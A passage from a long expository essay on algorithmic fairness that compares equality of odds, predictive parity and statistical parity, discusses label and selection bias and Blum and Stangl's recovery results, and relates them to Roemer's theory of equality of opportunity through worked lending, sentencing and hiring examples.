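When base rates differ, equality of odds also conflicts with predictive parity, which requires a favourable prediction to be equally reliable for every group. Among the people the bank selects, the ratio of those who will not repay to those who will is (1 − p)/p × F/T. At B, F/T is the same for both groups, but (1 − p)/p is 2 for experienced workers and 9 for young ones, so 54 per cent of the selected experienced workers repay and only 21 per cent of the selected young ones. Chouldechova proved the converse in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017): if base rates differ and the predictions are equally reliable, then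 the false positive rates or the false negative rates must differ. She found this pattern in COMPAS, the program at the centre of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

Some philosophers prefer a weaker criterion, *base rate tracking*, under which the gap between two groups' average risk scores should equal the gap between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that this criterion also conflicts with equality of odds, except in trivial cases. The formula for the gap suggests why, since equality of odds multiplies the gap in base rates by T − F, which is less than 1 unless the predictions are perfect.

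### Who pays for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues also argued that equality of odds shifts "the burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. Suppose a lender has little useful information about a small group. If it only wants profit, it may find it cheaper to refuse most of the group, including people who would repay, than to learn which members would repay. Under equality of odds, the lender can't use its better information about the majority unless it predicts equally well for the minority. It earns less until it does, so it has a reason to collect better data.

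They estimated the cost using the 2003 credit scores of 301,536 Americans. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. They then compared the lender's profit under several rules with the highest possible profit.

| Rule | Share of the highest possible profit |
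|---|---|
| One pass mark for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equality of odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With a single cutoff score for everyone, black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than white people who would not have. Under statistical parity, it was the other way round. Equality of odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities, and the lender had to treat everyone as if their scores were only as accurate as those of the group with the least accurate predictions. It also needed two cutoffs for each group and a lottery for people who scored between them.

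This supports the claim that equality of odds makes bad prediction costly, but not the claim that lenders would respond by predicting better, since they could also lend less. In the calculation, equality of odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

The choice of label also matters in this study. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they defaulted on any account, although they estimated that someone with an 18 per cent risk of this had only about a 2 per cent risk of defaulting on a particular new loan. A person they counted as a defaulter might therefore have repaid that loan. The researchers chose this label because a more common outcome made the differences between the criteria easier to see.

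Hardt and colleagues asked users to choose reliable labels and warned that measurements of the outcome might themselves be biased. They also thought that meeting equality of odds does not prove a procedure fair and that violating it does not prove it unfair, and they gave two cases in support. In the first, an insurer scores drivers on their driving record and the language they speak at home. Language predicts accidents only because it reveals a driver's group, so using it looks like profiling. In the second, a bank scores borrowers on wealth alone, which determines their chance of repaying whatever their race, but one race is poorer. Both scores violate equality of odds. Meeting it would mean ignoring language in the first case and giving the poorer race a bonus in the second. Hardt and colleagues constructed numbers that give both cases the same combined distribution of group, label and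 score, so nobody could tell from the data which of these changes they were making.

### Accurate records and equal groups

The derivation by Heidari and colleagues works only if people with the same true label deserve the same. That can be false because the label is inaccurate, or because it is accurate but reflects something the person is not to blame for.

In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, an early version of *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) distinguished the recorded label, which may be inaccurate, from the *construct*, the quality that matters to the decision. The construct corresponds to developed ability. In sentencing, the construct is whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the label is whether the police will catch her. In university admissions, the construct might be success as a student, and the label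 might be graduation within six years, which some able students don't achieve because they lack money.

*Disparity amplification* occurs when the gap in success rates between groups exceeds the gap in the construct, such as whether someone would really do a job well. If 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would do the job well, this definition accepts a gap in success rates of up to 20 points. On this account, a worldview supports a criterion if the criterion rules out amplification and allows the decisions of someone who judges the construct perfectly.

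Statistical parity always rules out amplification, because it leaves no gap between the groups' selection rates. It allows perfect judgement only if the groups are equal in the quality being judged, which is the worldview "we're all equal" applied to developed ability. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other are truly qualified, a decision-maker who satisfies parity can judge at most 85 per cent of people correctly, averaged over the two groups.

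Equality of odds fits the worldview "what you see is what you get", under which the label equals the construct. Perfect judgement then satisfies the criterion, and the gap in success rates is the real gap times T − F. Since T − F is at most 1, the gap in success rates cannot be larger than the real gap. If the records are wrong, it can be. The employer in the first example recorded 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B as qualified, and it selected 56 and 38 per cent of them. If 45 per cent of each group were really qualified, the employer would still satisfy equality of odds on the recorded labels, but it would create a gap of 18 points between equally able groups.

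In this scheme, the premise that Arif Khan and colleagues described is an assumption of statistical parity, in a version about developed ability. People who choose equality of odds because they trust the records have to accept that any recorded gap between groups is real.

Yeom and Tschantz thought both worldviews unlikely to be true in practice and defined one in between. Under their *α-hybrid* worldview, the real gap is a fraction α of the recorded gap. The groups are equal if α is 0, and the real gap is as large as the recorded one if α is 1, although the records may still be wrong about individuals. The matching test limits the gap in success rates to α times the recorded gap. If half the employer's recorded gap of 30 points is real, the limit is 15 points, and the employer's gap of 18 points exceeds it.

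An employer that satisfies equality of odds passes this test only if T − F is no greater than α. For this employer T − F is 0.6, so it passes if at least 60 per cent of the recorded gap is real. An employer that predicted the labels perfectly would have a T − F of 1 and would fail if any part of the gap were false. Predicting a biased label more accurately makes the amplification worse, although Hardt and colleagues counted the incentive to predict better as a merit of their criterion.

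α is hard to choose. If it is too low, the employer has to reject able people or accept less able ones, and if it is too high, the employer can amplify the gap. Yeom and Tschantz left the value to "social research and public dialogue". Their test also measures only the size of the gap. They gave the example of a model that is right about everybody in one group and wrong about everybody in the other. If half of each group is qualified, the model selects half of each and does not amplify any gap. They therefore did not regard passing the test as proof of fairness. They offered no algorithm for enforcing it because they thought a failure should lead to an investigation of its cause.

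Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, applied these ideas to universities that predict which students will do badly in order to help them. They recommended equality of odds because they accepted the label as given. They acknowledged that teachers' marks may be biased, but argued that the marks, once set, determine who qualifies for a master's programme, so a student whom biased marks would keep out needs help whatever her real ability.

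This argument works because the university wants to prevent the recorded outcome. It would fail if the university used the same predictions to decide who deserves a place, since the biased marks would then count against the student as if they showed a lack of ability. Being flagged also benefits a student only if she needs the help, whereas nearly every applicant wants a job offer. If minority students are more often at risk, equality of odds gives them more of the help, and Dunkelau and Duong expected this to narrow the gap over time without closing it.

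### One threshold, different error rates

Even if the label is accurate, a decision-maker who holds everyone to the same standard will usually violate equality of odds, as the judges did with the corrected warrior test. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics* (2024) gives an example from Grant. Professional thieves have a 90 per cent chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10 per cent chance. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. Suppose a judge detains all the professionals and releases all the amateurs.

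| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 91 of 110 | 19 of 110 |
| Detained, among those who would not reoffend | 10 of 19 (53%) | 1 of 91 (1%) |
| Released, among those who would reoffend | 1 of 91 (1%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The judge treats professionals the same way in both groups but detains harmless people 48 times as often in group 1 as in group 2. The rates differ because most harmless people in group 1 are professionals, while nearly all of those in group 2 are amateurs.

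Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. A biased judge would demand more of one group than of the other, and this shows at the margin, among people who only just pass or fail. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the margin, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, made this their main objection to equality of odds and related criteria. They preferred to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

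Their threshold comes from weighing the harm of detention against the harm of violent crime. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, a judge should detain anybody whose risk of committing one is above 25 per cent. They applied this to defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white ones for violent offences. A single threshold of 25 per cent produced a much higher false positive rate for black defendants. Under the same trade-off, the best way to equalise the rates was to use thresholds of 31 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. The paper prints these two thresholds the wrong way round, as shown by its later statement that the threshold is too strict for white defendants.

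Under those thresholds, a judge would detain a white defendant with a 20 per cent risk and release a black defendant with a 30 per cent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that this could hurt both groups, because people who commit violent crimes usually know their victims, so black communities would suffer most of the crimes by released black defendants.

They also disputed that unequal error rates show that the decision-maker knows less about one group. In Broward County, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76 per cent of the time among black defendants and 75 per cent among white ones. The scores were about equally informative for both groups, yet the false positive rates differed widely. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise these rates by blurring the scores of black defendants until the 76 per cent fell to 57, barely better than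 chance. This is an objection to requiring only equal false positive rates. Equality of odds also requires equal true positive rates, and scores that poor would miss most of the black defendants who went on to reoffend, so the example does not undermine Hardt's argument about incentives.

A false positive rate can also fall while a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose 1,000 black defendants would not reoffend and judges detain 200 of them, a rate of 20 per cent. Prosecutors then start charging people with minor drug offences, which adds 500 black defendants who would not reoffend, and judges release them all. The rate falls to 13 per cent, although 500 more people have been through the courts.

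Equality of odds does not require equal base rates. The bank's setting B satisfies it with base rates of 33 and 10 per cent, although the review that retells Grant's example reports that many researchers consider equal base rates a requirement for using such criteria. A single threshold gives equal error rates if risk has the same distribution in every group, and otherwise only by coincidence or through perfect prediction. Anyone who expects a fair procedure to meet equality of odds without adjustment is therefore assuming something like equal groups. This assumption is the closest the 2021 claim comes to being true of equality of odds, but it concerns the risks that a judge or lender can estimate, not native talent.

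*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that practitioners still commonly use error rates to look for bias, with the help of toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn.

### Replies to the objection

Better prediction reduces the problem, and perfect prediction would remove it. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found in simulations that the degree of infra-marginality stays within a certain distance of the error rate, and concluded that accurate classifiers have little of it. But the distance was large, at 0.38 for a classifier with a 30 per cent error rate. This argument is also of little use to a judge, because nobody can predict reoffending with nearly the accuracy it requires.

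Another answer is to allow some difference in error rates, in proportion to the difference in base rates. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes the condition

gap in false positive rates ≤ λ × gap in base rates,

where λ is a number that the user chooses by weighing the cost of each kind of mistake against the cost of unequal rates. If λ is 0, the group with the higher base rate may not have a higher false positive rate. If λ is very large, even a slight difference in base rates excuses any difference in error rates. In the example of the thieves, the gap in false positive rates is about 52 points and the gap in base rates about 65, so the judge passes if λ is at least 0.8. This is a sensible compromise when the base rates are right. When police arrest one group too readily, its base rate goes up, and so does the number of harmless members whom a judge may detain.

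A defender of equality of odds can also change what counts as a mistake. The judge detained ten professionals from group 1 who would not have reoffended, but each had a 90 per cent risk when the judge decided. If the label is "has a risk above the threshold" instead of "will reoffend", the judge made no mistakes in either group and satisfied equality of odds. This seems right if defendants should be judged by the danger they pose and not by what later happens. But a court can observe a new offence and can only estimate a risk, so anyone checking whether the judge satisfied the criterion would have to rely on the kind of risk scores that the criterion was meant to test.

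The single threshold also depends on the label. Broward County's figures are for rearrests, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged that rearrests only approximate reoffending. Suppose police catch three quarters of reoffenders in one group and half in the other. A 25 per cent risk of rearrest then means a 33 per cent risk of reoffending in the first group and a 50 per cent risk in the second. A judge who applied one threshold to the scores would detain people from the first group while releasing more dangerous people from the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggested predicting arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones, because researchers believe police record violent offences more evenly. They also saw no easy solution where only arrests and convictions can be observed.

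## Learning from biased records when talent is equal

An employer who distrusts the recorded labels usually cannot look up the true ones. Computer scientists have asked whether a fairness criterion could make up for this. Suppose two groups are equally able but the record makes one look worse. A program trained on that record will reject too many people from that group. Requiring the program to satisfy a criterion such as equal true positive rates might lead it to make the decisions it would have made with an accurate record.

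Whether this works depends on how the record is biased. *Label bias* means that the record includes the right people but some of their labels are wrong. *Selection bias* means that the record leaves out some people more often than others. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. An American health care algorithm had biased labels because it used patients' costs to measure their needs, and hospitals had spent less on black patients with the same needs. The Dutch tax administration trained a fraud model on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same offence. If so, the data may have left out many Dutch fraudsters.

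### Recovering the best rule

In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl studied a group A with an accurate record and a group B with a distorted one. They assumed that the best possible rule accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in both, so the true base rates are equal. The rule may rely on different signs of ability in each group, so what an employer learns from A's record may not work for B.

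The following example fits their model. An employer has data on 800 people from A and 400 from B. In each group, half the applications are strong and half are weak. Of the people with strong applications, 75 per cent do the job well, compared with 25 per cent of those with weak ones. The best rule is to hire everyone with a strong application and nobody else, which gives the wrong decision for 300 of the 1,200 people.

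Now suppose B's records are distorted in one of two ways. Under label bias, prejudiced managers record 60 per cent of B's good workers as bad. Under selection bias, 80 per cent of B's good workers are missing from the data, perhaps because they took jobs elsewhere.

| | True numbers | Record with label bias | Record with selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 300 good, 100 bad | 300 good, 100 bad | 300 good, 100 bad |
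| A, weak | 100 good, 300 bad | 100 good, 300 bad | 100 good, 300 bad |
| B, strong | 150 good, 50 bad | 60 good, 140 bad | 30 good, 50 bad |
| B, weak | 50 good, 150 bad | 20 good, 180 bad | 10 good, 150 bad |

A program that minimises mistakes on either record will reject everyone from B, because even B's strong applicants are mostly recorded as bad workers. This raises the true number of mistakes from 300 to 400.

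Suppose the employer also requires equal true positive rates on the record. The best rule meets this requirement despite the distortion. It hires 300 of A's 400 good workers, or 75 per cent. Among B's recorded good workers, it hires 60 of 80 under label bias and 30 of 40 under selection bias, also 75 per cent. The distortion removed the same proportion of good workers from the strong and the weak applicants, so it didn't change B's rate.

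The program can now reject everybody from B only if it rejects everybody from A too. Under label bias, rejecting B's strong applicants avoids 80 recorded mistakes, but rejecting A's strong applicants adds 200. The program therefore does better by hiring the strong applicants from both groups. Blum and Stangl proved that only three rules need to be compared: the best rule, rejecting everyone and hiring everyone.

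Let r be B's share of the population and e the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong. Let k be the share of B's good workers who remain in the data, m the share of B's bad workers who remain, and h the share of the remaining good workers whom managers record as bad. With enough data, the program finds the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k(1 − 2h) − em] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)m − ek(1 − 2h)] > 0.

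The first condition makes the best rule look better than rejecting everyone, and the second makes it look better than hiring everyone. Both conditions hold under label bias in the example, where the two sums are 0.2 and 0.6. They would hold for any amount of distortion if B made up at most a third of the population and the best rule were wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. But A has to be large enough to outweigh B's distorted record. If A had fewer than 320 people in the example, the program would reject everyone from both groups.

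The table shows the real number of mistakes under each criterion, counting everyone missing from the record.

| Requirement on the record | Label bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| Equal true positive rates | 300 | 300 |
| Equality of odds | 375 | 300 |
| Statistical parity | 300 | 325 |

Equality of odds fails under label bias because the records count some of B's good workers as bad, so hiring them looks like a false positive. According to the records, the best rule hires 44 per cent of B's bad workers and 25 per cent of A's. To equalise these rates, the program rejects 9 per cent of A's strong applicants and hires 28 per cent of A's weak ones.

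Statistical parity fails under selection bias. Many of B's strong applicants are missing from the records, so the best rule hires only a third of B's recorded applicants but half of A's. To equalise the rates, the program also hires a quarter of B's weak applicants. Blum and Stangl rejected parity for both kinds of distortion, but their counterexample concerns selection bias, and parity works under label bias in this example.

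Another method, *reweighting*, counts B's recorded successes more heavily until they make up the same share as A's. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also uses reweighting to try to recover an unbiased label, which it assumes exists. Blum and Stangl showed that simple reweighting can correct either distortion alone but may fail when both occur. Suppose 60 of 240 people in B are good workers. Managers record half of the good workers as bad, and two thirds of the 180 bad workers are missing from the data. The record then shows 30 good workers among 120 people. That is a quarter, the true share, so reweighting changes nothing even though half of the good workers are still labelled bad.

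### When the premises fail

Now suppose that the groups really differ, and only a quarter of B's applications are strong. Strong and weak applicants are as likely to be good workers as before, so 150 people in B (38 per cent) are good workers, compared with 50 per cent in A. Unequal schools could cause this gap even if the groups had equal native talent, so the theorem requires the groups to be equal in developed ability.

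The best rule now hires 75 of B's 150 good workers, a true positive rate of 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in A. If the employer requires equal rates, the program rejects a third of A's strong applicants, even if the record is perfectly accurate. With the same label bias, it makes about 367 real mistakes, while a program without the requirement would reject all of B and make 350. With label bias and 1,600 people in A instead of 800, the program would hire all of A's strong applicants and half of B's weak ones.

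Equal base rates are not enough either. Suppose half of each group are good workers, but applications are more informative for A, where 90 per cent of strong applicants and 10 per cent of weak ones are good. The best rule then has a true positive rate of 90 per cent in A and 75 per cent in B, so the requirement of equal true positive rates excludes it. Under label bias, the program rejects a sixth of A's strong applicants, which lowers A's rate to 75 per cent.

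Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also stated that recovery still works when some people are harder to predict than others, as long as the base rates are equal, but the example with more informative applications in A contradicts this. The example with selection bias meets their conditions for recovery through statistical parity, yet parity still fails there. Their result for more general data avoids these problems by assuming that the best rule has equal true positive rates.

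The distortion must also affect strong and weak applicants alike. Suppose managers hide 80 per cent of the successes of B's strong applicants and none of those of its weak applicants, perhaps because they resent ambitious people from B. The record then shows 30 good workers among the 200 strong applicants and 50 among the 200 weak ones. With equal true positive rates, the program hires all of B's weak applicants and none of its strong ones, and makes about 533 real mistakes. Favier and colleagues also assume that distortion depends only on a person's group and true label, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

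### Accuracy against the true label

Most early studies of fair machine learning found that programs became less accurate as they became fairer. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan objected that researchers had measured accuracy against the same biased labels that made the fairness methods necessary. They simulated data in which the true label did not depend on the group, and then added label bias. They also used the COMPAS data on reoffending, treating the recorded labels as true and adding bias to them. In some COMPAS tests, they selected cases so that the groups had equal rates of reoffending. They compared several programs, three of which aimed at statistical parity, and ran each experiment ten times.

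The fairer programs were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary program when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias. The result depended on the groups being equal. When Wick and colleagues tested on COMPAS data in which reoffending rates differed, making the programs fairer reduced accuracy even against the true labels, and helped only after they had added a lot of label bias.

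*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also lowered the chance that people with positive labels from the disadvantaged group would appear in the training data. An ordinary program then treated that group unfairly, while two of the programs that aimed at parity overcorrected and treated the other group unfairly. The third avoided both problems by equalising success rates among unlabelled people who had not gone through the biased selection. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer called the need for such people a critical limitation, since it is not obvious where to find them. An employer might have a complete list of its applicants, but not of the people who never applied.

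Favier and colleagues explained these results mathematically. Label bias changes people's labels but not who is in the data, so a rule that selects equal shares of both groups in reality also does so in the biased data. Selection bias changes who is in the data. Favier and colleagues proved that if it hurts only one group, the fair rule will generally select unequal shares in the biased data, even if the groups are equal in reality. A program that equalises the shares in that data therefore moves away from the fair rule.

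They tested this on artificial data with equal base rates, again in ten runs. The program that reduced disparity during training performed best under label bias but did poorly under selection bias. According to their theory, reweighting should have worked best under selection bias, but it did worse than expected. They suspected that random forests, the type of program they had trained, respond less to weights than other types do.

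### Another condition called "we're all equal"

Friedler and colleagues introduced the name "We're All Equal" for the assumption that groups have the same distribution of the quality being judged. This is the usual sense, and Dunkelau and Duong also follow it. In *How to be fair?*, Favier and colleagues use the name for a different condition, that people with the same recorded attributes have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Men and women with the same degree would then be equally likely to be qualified, but a larger share of men could be qualified overall if more of them had advanced degrees.

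An invented dataset in the paper shows how much this matters.

| Degree | Men recorded as qualified | Women recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose that label bias affects people of the same sex at random, regardless of their degree, and that the percentages are exact. Every man with a doctorate is recorded as qualified and no man with a bachelor's degree is, so the men's labels must be accurate. Two thirds of the women with doctorates are recorded as qualified, so managers can have hidden at most a third of qualified women's successes. At most 15 of the 37 women, or 41 per cent, are then really qualified, compared with 71 per cent of the men. Label bias therefore cannot have produced this record from two groups with equal base rates.

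The record does fit the other condition. For every degree, the recorded rate for women is two thirds of the rate for men. If managers hid a third of women's successes, men and women with the same degree were equally likely to be qualified, even though 71 per cent of all men were qualified and only 41 per cent of all women.

The condition in *How to be fair?* would resemble Rawls's principle if the recorded attributes were native talent and motivation. But degrees depend partly on schooling and family money, so the condition can hold in a society with very unequal opportunities. Someone who reads "we're all equal" in the usual sense might wrongly conclude that statistical parity follows.

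Favier and colleagues also give a dataset that label bias could have produced from groups with equal base rates. Their method can't determine the true rate, since any value between a third and two thirds would fit the data. Such a test can therefore rule out equal base rates under an assumed form of bias, but it can't confirm them.

### Tests with biased and fairer labels

Simulations depend on the researcher's model of bias. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, instead built a dataset that gives each person two labels, a fair one and one from human decision-makers who were biased against men. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, says the dataset is meant to test how well a program can predict the fair labels after learning from the biased ones.

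*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares fairness methods on this dataset, which covers 856 school pupils. The biased labels are people's guesses about how the pupils did at school, and the fairer labels are the pupils' actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained programs on the guesses and averaged their measurements over five random splits of the data. Fairer programs were less accurate when judged by the guesses but more accurate when judged by the actual results. The methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy when judged by the guesses did worse when judged by the actual results.

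This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people made the biased guesses. But the dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues expected some bias to remain in the actual results. A pupil's results also reflect her schooling, so they measure developed ability more than native talent.

They also tested ten methods on American census data. On a task about public health insurance, an ordinary program was right 78.8 per cent of the time. The most accurate method that kept every group's selection rate within 10 per cent of the average, for sex, age and race separately, was right 77.5 per cent of the time. Because the data has only one set of labels, nobody can tell whether the lost 1.3 points were real accuracy or agreement with biased records.

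Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, added bias to real datasets that showed little discrimination. For label bias, they subtracted a penalty from the disadvantaged group's scores, added random noise and then applied the pass mark. On an exam scored from 0 to 100, a bias setting of 0.2 would take 10 points off each member's score. For selection bias, they removed members of the group from the data in three ways, including at random and with a higher chance of removal for low scorers.

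Legast and colleagues trained programs on the altered data and tested them on the unaltered data. Fairness and accuracy did not conflict on these tests, nor did group and individual fairness. Which correction worked best depended on the type of bias, its strength and the dataset, which supports the theory that no criterion repairs every record. However, they treated the original datasets as fair, so their results show how to recover equality where it exists but don't establish whether it exists in a particular case.

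Users of *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describe how they think the bias arose instead of imposing a fairness criterion, and the program uses that description to predict the unbiased labels. If users knew exactly how many of B's successes managers had hidden, they wouldn't need to assume that the groups were equal, but they can't work out that number from the record alone.

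## Ranking people within their own group

An employer who thinks applicants' records understate one group's ability has to guess by how much. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998) and later papers, the economist John Roemer proposed comparing people only with others from the same background, which seems to make the guess unnecessary. He mostly applied the idea to school budgets and taxes, but an employer could rank job applicants in the same way.

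### Types and ranks

Like Lefranc and colleagues, Roemer separates the effects of circumstances, such as a person's race, sex or parents' education, from those of effort. A *type* consists of everyone with the same circumstances.

Effort depends on circumstances. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of Opportunity: A Progress Report*, imagines an advantaged type whose members' efforts are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and a disadvantaged type whose efforts are spread evenly from 0.25 to 1.25. Someone with an effort of 1.25 has tried as hard as anyone in the disadvantaged type, but three quarters of the advantaged type have tried harder than that. Roemer therefore measures effort by *rank*, a person's position within her own type. Two people of different types who each outrank 60 per cent of their own type count as having tried equally hard, and equality of opportunity requires them to have equal prospects.

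Heidari and colleagues, whose Rawlsian model compares people by absolute merit, showed the difference with an example of four job applicants, in which gender is the circumstance and years of education are the effort.

| | Years of education | Rank within own gender |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |

The Rawlsian model gives Alice and Bob the same prospects, because both have five years of education. Roemer's gives Alice the same prospects as Ben. Suppose the employer has two jobs. If it hires by years of education, Ben gets one job, and Alice and Bob draw lots for the other. If it hires by rank within each group, Alice and Ben get the jobs, though Bob has as much education as Alice.

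Four people are too few for this to be convincing, since Anna may simply have disliked school. Roemer's method needs types so large that chance can't explain the differences between them. He gives an example in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* in which about a million people fall into 128 types of about 8,000 each.

### Equal rates by construction

In this example, Roemer's effort numbers represent thousands of hours of training. Type A has 1,000 members, who have each trained for 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Type B has 400 members, who have each trained for 250 to 1,250 hours. An employer has 420 jobs.

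With a single pass mark, the employer would hire everyone with more than 1,580 hours. All 420 would come from A, because nobody in B has trained for that long. If it instead ranked people within their own type, it would hire the top 30 per cent of each: 300 people from A with at least 1,700 hours and 120 from B with at least 950. The success rate among all members would then be 30 per cent in both types, which would satisfy statistical parity.

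The same would happen with any other numbers, because 30 per cent of every type is in its top 30 per cent. Write p(π) for the chance of success at rank π, with ranks running from the 1st to the 100th centile. Then

R(A) = Σ p(π) × (share of A at rank π).

Each centile contains one per cent of every type, so the sum is the same for all types. The inference that Arif Khan and colleagues described holds only if talent and motivation are in fact equally distributed. Ranks are equally distributed by definition, so Roemer (2009) can state the goal in *How to Equalize Opportunities* as making the distribution of outcomes as equal as possible across types.

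Statistical parity alone does not guarantee that people of the same rank within their groups have the same prospects. An employer can hire at equal rates from both groups while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Roemer's theory therefore supports hiring the best people within each group as well as hiring at equal rates.

Roemer looks at the type that does worst at each rank and chooses the policy that makes those worst outcomes as good as possible on average. He does not require strict equality, which a government could achieve by making everyone equally badly off. With 420 jobs to give out, no policy does better by Roemer's measure than hiring 30 per cent of each type.

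### Why a type's effort should not count against its members

Treating 950 hours in B as equal to 1,700 hours in A needs a justification. Roemer (2000), in *Equalizing Opportunities for Human Development (in One Country)*, argues that the distribution of effort within a group is a characteristic of the group, not of any individual. A member of B did not choose to grow up among people who train less, so she should not lose a job because of it, but she remains responsible for where she ranks within B.

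One objection to this argument is that a distribution consists of individual efforts. If each person is responsible for her own effort, people could be responsible for the entire gap between two types. Roemer would answer that thousands of people in one type are unlikely to try less than thousands in another unless something about their circumstances makes effort harder.

That answer assumes that the propensity to make an effort has the same distribution in both types. Suppose that a person's hours depend on her propensity and her circumstances, and that within each type, more willing people always train longer. Ranking a type's members by hours then gives the same order as ranking them by propensity. But people at the 70th centile of A and B have the same propensity only if its distribution is the same in both types. In that case, the whole gap in hours between them is due to circumstances.

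The next table shows what happens if only part of the 750-hour gap between A and B is due to circumstances. The employer credits everyone in B with the hours they lost because of circumstances and hires the 420 people with the highest totals.

| Share of the gap due to circumstances | Success rate in A | Success rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% |
| Half | 41% | 3% |
| Four fifths | 34% | 19% |
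| All | 30% | 30% |

The rates are so sensitive partly because the example has sharp upper limits on training. Still, hiring people by rank within their own group gives everyone the full credit, so it gives B too many jobs if circumstances explain only four fifths of the gap.

Roemer compares Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Both are at the 60th centile of income for their type, so he says they have tried equally hard, even though Jack may have studied for many more hours. But he adds that this judgement makes sense only with a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder. If people in one town practise chess more than people in the next town, and nobody can name an obstacle, there is little reason to rank players within their own town.

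Roemer's position is harder to refute because he counts genes as circumstances. Even if groups differed in inborn industriousness, he would hold that they should do equally well. But if two members of the same type differ in industriousness for genetic reasons, the difference counts as effort in his ranking. A luck egalitarian would have to explain why the same inborn trait excuses a group but not the individuals within it. Sorting people into types by their genes as well would avoid the inconsistency, but nobody has the data to do this.

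### Preferences that groups share

The dispute over effort also depends on what people are responsible for. In *Inequality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy distinguish the preference view, that people are responsible for their preferences, from the control view, that they are responsible only for what they control. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the economist Marc Fleurbaey hold the preference view, while the philosopher G. A. Cohen and Roemer himself hold the control view.

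Suppose a girl grows up poor, does badly in an underfunded school and comes to dislike education, and she considers that dislike part of who she is. Cohen would not hold her responsible for the low wage that follows. In *Equality of Opportunity* (2013), Roemer and Trannoy think Dworkin presumably would hold her responsible. They accept that treating a type's distribution of effort as a circumstance makes sense on the control view but not on the preference view.

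The philosopher Brian Barry wanted to reward absolute effort. If a pupil studied for 1,700 hours because her parents insisted on it, Barry would say that she did the work, whoever made her do it. Roemer would compare her only with other children of insistent parents, among whom 1,700 hours may be ordinary. Jenkins objects that Roemer sees no problem in comparing the efforts of people in radically unequal circumstances.

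### Predictive parity as a ranking rule

Heidari and colleagues used Roemer's idea to derive predictive value parity, which applies predictive parity to unfavourable predictions as well as favourable ones. They set a person's merit equal to her predicted label and her actual utility equal to her true label, so her advantage is the true label minus the predicted one. Someone predicted to succeed has an advantage of 0 if she succeeds and −1 if she fails, while someone predicted to fail has an advantage of 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails. Since there are only two possible predictions, they treated them as the only two ranks. Giving people of the same rank the same prospects then requires each prediction to come true equally often in every group.

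They illustrated this with an online course that ends in a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year before trying again, and a program predicts from their study behaviour whether they would pass. Heidari and colleagues treated passing as the benefit, and considered it plausible to hold students responsible for how their studying affects their chances of passing. Students from different groups may study differently, but a prediction that they will pass should be equally reliable across groups.

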